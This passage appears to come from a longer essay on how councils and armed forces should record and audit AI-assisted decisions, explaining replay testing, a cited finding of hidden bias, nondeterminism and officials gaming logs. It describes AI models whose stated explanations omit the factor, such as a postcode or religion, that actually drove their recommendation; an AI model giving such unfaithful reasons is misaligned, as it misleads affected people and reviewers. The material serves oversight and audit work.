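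Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, focuses on the record of a single decision. A reader should be able to use the record to explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses, including two that officials could easily forget: what the decision does not establish, and what must stay true for it to hold. In the specific letter in Case A, the 25 hours depend on the woman having about two bad days a week. If the record states this, she knows to ask for a new review when her bad days become more frequent.

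Brandes also examined 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the first coding. A more important finding for AI drafting is that a false record can pass every automatic check, because software can confirm that a field contains text but not that the text is true. To test whether it is true, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the record, preferably written by someone the decision-maker does not control. If the officer wrote that she phoned the therapist, the clinic's phone log would be good evidence.

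### Replay, step by step

To find out what drove a recommendation, the reviewer can replay the model on the stored inputs. (Some developers use the word for playing back a saved session, as *NovaFabric* (2026) explains. That reconstructs what happened but does not test why.) Replay has four steps:

1. Restore exactly what the model received, with the same version, instructions and settings.
2. Run the unchanged file many times to learn how often the model makes the same recommendation.
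3. Change one item in the file and run it equally often.
4. Compare the two rates, then repeat the test with other items.

The second step is necessary because a fresh run may turn out differently even if nobody has changed anything. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which uses replay to find the step at which an AI agent's task went wrong, therefore compares each altered run with runs that repeat the agent's original action.

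The following results for Case A are invented. An expert working for an ombudsman runs the model 100 times on each of three versions of the woman's file and counts how often it recommends a cut.

| Version of the file | Runs that recommend a cut |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93 |
| Without the stated medical ground (all the evidence that her mobility has improved) | 91 |
| With only her postcode changed | 40 |

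Removing the medical ground changed the figure by only two percentage points. Two batches of 100 runs on the same file could easily differ by that much, but with this many runs the expert cannot rule out a true effect of up to about ten points. Changing the postcode lowered the figure by 53 points, which is far too much to be chance.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures faithfulness by comparing how much each factor affects a model's answers with how often its explanations mention that factor. The draft letter does badly by that standard because it gives improved mobility as the only reason and never mentions where the woman lives.

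The expert should still run a fourth version, with the postcode changed and the medical ground removed. If the model still recommends a cut about 40 times, the medical ground probably had little influence at either address. If the figure falls to 5, the medical ground matters at the second address, but at her real address the model recommends a cut with or without it.

The postcode result could also have an innocent explanation. The new postcode may not match the doctor's surgery named in the file, and that inconsistency might make the model less likely to recommend any change. Or one address may be closer to shops and care agencies than the other. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that changing one factor allows a comparison but does not by itself prove a cause. The expert could try ten other postcodes, including some from nearby streets with the same services, and change the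 surgery's name to match. If the model recommends fewer cuts only when the postcode belongs to a richer area, the innocent explanations become much less likely.

Smaller effects can be detected only across many files. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test for hiring, loans and university admissions. Using 2,500 synthetic loan applications, they found that Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the file gave them a minority religion. Where this changed the decision, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4 per cent of responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debts as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Random variation across 100 runs on one woman's file would hide an effect of 3.7 points, so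 the council would have to test its model on many files before anyone complained.

### What the reruns leave open about the officer

The results would be the same whatever the officer did, because replay tests only the model. If she had already settled on 26 hours and written that figure down when she opened the draft, the postcode distorted the advice she received but probably not her own reasons. If she approved the draft after 40 seconds, the postcode probably determined the woman's hours, although the officer had no idea that it mattered.

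A reviewer can rerun the model with a different postcode but can't rerun the officer's decision, so the reviewer has to rely on when she opened documents, her edits, her notes and what she did in similar cases. By rerunning the model, the reviewer can learn how much depends on this evidence about the officer. If the model had recommended the cut whatever the postcode, and only when the file contained evidence of improvement, a hasty signature would have done less damage.

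### The record for Case B

The commander's record needs everything in the council's table and several items that a care review does not.

| Item | Contents in Case B |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | The original images, vehicle tracks and recording of the call, with the time of each and the time it reached the staff |
| Model | The version, the signs it looked for, the score needed for a nomination, and where anyone had tested it |
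| Time available | When the rationale arrived, how long the attack could wait, and what else the commander had to decide |
| Further checks | Requests for another drone flight, including refusals and the reasons for them |
| Alternatives | Waiting, using a smaller weapon or attacking the lorries on an empty road, with the reason for rejecting each |
| Legal adviser's view | The advice, the facts it assumed and any disagreement |
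| Commander's statement | The expected military advantage, the expected harm to the clinic, and why the attack should go ahead |

Part of this record dates from before the warehouse was nominated as a target. Wolf argues that the duty to take precautions already applies when a force chooses which features count as signs of a target. If an officer decided months earlier that lorries arriving at night were a sign of a weapons store, the investigator needs that officer's reasons too.

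Where the model was tested matters because models often fail in unfamiliar surroundings. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained to recognise flooded buildings in Houston, which may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The paper also points out that more data cannot remove some kinds of uncertainty, such as what an enemy will do next. The commander's statement should therefore include what remained unknown, for instance whether patients were sleeping in the clinic.

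The law judges the commander on the information available at the time, so the record has to show when each piece of information arrived. Suppose a drone photographs an ambulance outside the warehouse at 14:00, the missile hits at 15:00, and an analyst first looks at the photograph at 15:30. The commander did not know about the ambulance, but whether the commander should have known depends on whether anyone could have looked at the photograph sooner. The record must therefore include the staff's workload and the time available.

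Investigators who replay the decision should first run the model on exactly what it received before the attack. They should leave out any photograph of the wreckage, because the model may well recognise medical supplies in it, and that would prove nothing about the decision. In a separate test, they can add the ambulance photograph to find out whether a quicker check would have changed the recommendation. The record should stay open until the weapon hits, because the duty to cancel an attack lasts as long as cancelling is possible. Whatever troops later find in the crates belongs in a separate file on how often the model is right.

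### Random variation and retired models

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to changes in how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the group affects that order. The resulting differences can change which token ranks highest, which in turn affects the rest of the text.

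*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models at this setting by asking each of them 500 hard legal questions 20 times. Claude 3.5 gave contradictory answers to 10.6 per cent of the questions and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 per cent. A legal expert compared some of the contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in them, only different weight given to the same arguments. These models are long out of date, and the questions came from cases that had divided the judges. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also finds that this variation has a significant effect on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible effect when one token is almost certain. A single rerun therefore proves least when the decision is close.

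An organisation that runs its own model can reproduce its outputs exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does this but runs about 34 per cent slower. Exact reproduction would help an investigator who suspects that someone has altered a stored output. An investigator who wants to find out what drove a recommendation can usually do so with 100 ordinary runs.

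A missing model is a bigger obstacle. If the woman appeals nine months later, the supplier may have withdrawn the version that produced her draft. Suppliers also change models without telling customers, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), which advises researchers to record the version and date and keep the raw outputs. A newer model might ignore the postcode, but that would not show whether the old one did. The council could require the supplier to keep each version available until the deadline for appeals has passed, or choose a model it can download and store. Failing that, it could replay a sample of cases every month while the model is still available.

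### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Trade secrecy is less of an obstacle to replay than to other kinds of explanation. Arcuschin and colleagues needed only to send text to the models and read the replies, so a supplier can allow the same test without revealing how its model works. The supplier may still hide its standing instructions or the full reasoning trace. Caputo would require agencies to identify what a supplier withholds and why, so a court could decide whether the secrecy was justified.

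When material is classified, an investigator with security clearance can still replay the nomination in Case B, but the clinic's staff cannot suggest what to change. The woman in Case A might suspect her postcode because a neighbour lost hours too. A nurse at the clinic might know that its oxygen arrives at night in long crates, but nobody would think to ask her.

Privacy is a reason to keep less information. The record in Case A contains health data, and each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. The record also shows how the officer works, and a manager could use it to punish her for reading slowly. The council can reduce both risks by restricting who may open the record, logging each access, and deleting the record once the time for appeals and audits has passed.

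Text is cheap to store. If each care review produces 5 megabytes, 5,000 reviews a year fit on a cheap memory stick. The three batches of replay are also affordable. With a file of 50,000 tokens and an assumed price of £2 per million tokens, 300 runs cost about £30, much less than a day of the expert's time. Drone video takes up far more space. At 3 gigabytes an hour, ten hours of video for each of 1,000 targets would fill 30 terabytes, which an armed force can afford to store but cannot easily search. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything can make a process harder to understand, because reviewers have too much to sift through.

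### Officials who write for the log

People behave differently when they know someone will read the record. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 thought the changes were positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded the record-keeping, and one described people who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. People in councils and armies face similar temptations, but the proportions may differ there because the researchers recruited software professionals online.

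If the council's software measures how long the assessment stays open, an officer can leave it open without reading it. The measurement is therefore better at disproving an officer's claim to have read the assessment than at supporting it. Twelve seconds is too short to read a 30-page file, but an officer who had it open for 20 minutes may not have read it either. Staff may also stop entering their doubts in the system and discuss them in person instead, leaving no record for a reviewer to find.

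### Full logs, samples and a statement written first

An organisation can log every case in full, examine a sample closely, or have the official write a short statement before seeing the AI draft.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full log of every case | Anyone who appeals can have her own case replayed | Holds the most personal data, and few people will ever read it |
| Close review of a 5 per cent sample | Can reveal patterns, such as an effect of postcodes | Misses 19 cases in 20 |
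| Short statement before the draft | Best evidence of what the official thought independently | Takes time, and officials can write empty formulas |

With 5,000 reviews a year, the sample would contain 250 cases. If the postcode changed the recommendation in one case in ten, the sample would probably include about 25 such cases, enough to alert the council. The woman's case has only a 5 per cent chance of being sampled, so a council that kept records only for the sample would usually have no record to give someone who appealed.

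The early statement could be very short: "Between 26 and 32 hours. The therapist saw her wash and cook, but on bad days she can't stand for long. I need to count the bad days." At three minutes each, 5,000 statements a year would take 250 hours, or roughly seven weeks of one officer's time. The software could keep the draft locked until the officer had saved her statement. If she then accepted 25 hours, she would record why, and a reviewer could check her reason against the care workers' notes.

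She could still cheat by writing "reduced needs, see file" every time, but a statement that includes a number is harder to fake over many cases. If her early figure matched the model's exactly in all 300 reviews, she had probably found a way to see the drafts first.

For decisions as serious as the one in Case A, it is probably best to keep the inputs, outputs and model version for every case until the time for appeals has passed, to replay a sample regularly, and to require the early statement whenever an officer may reduce someone's care. Less important uses need less, and a tool that corrects grammar in parking permits needs almost no log. Orbea and Froude argue in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* that American courts should examine AI that drafts or analyses more closely than AI that finds documents, and more closely still where rights or safety are at stake.

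The commander in Case B has time to write half a page. If fighters were shooting from the warehouse, the commander could instead say over a recorded radio channel what the target was, who was nearby and why the attack could not wait.
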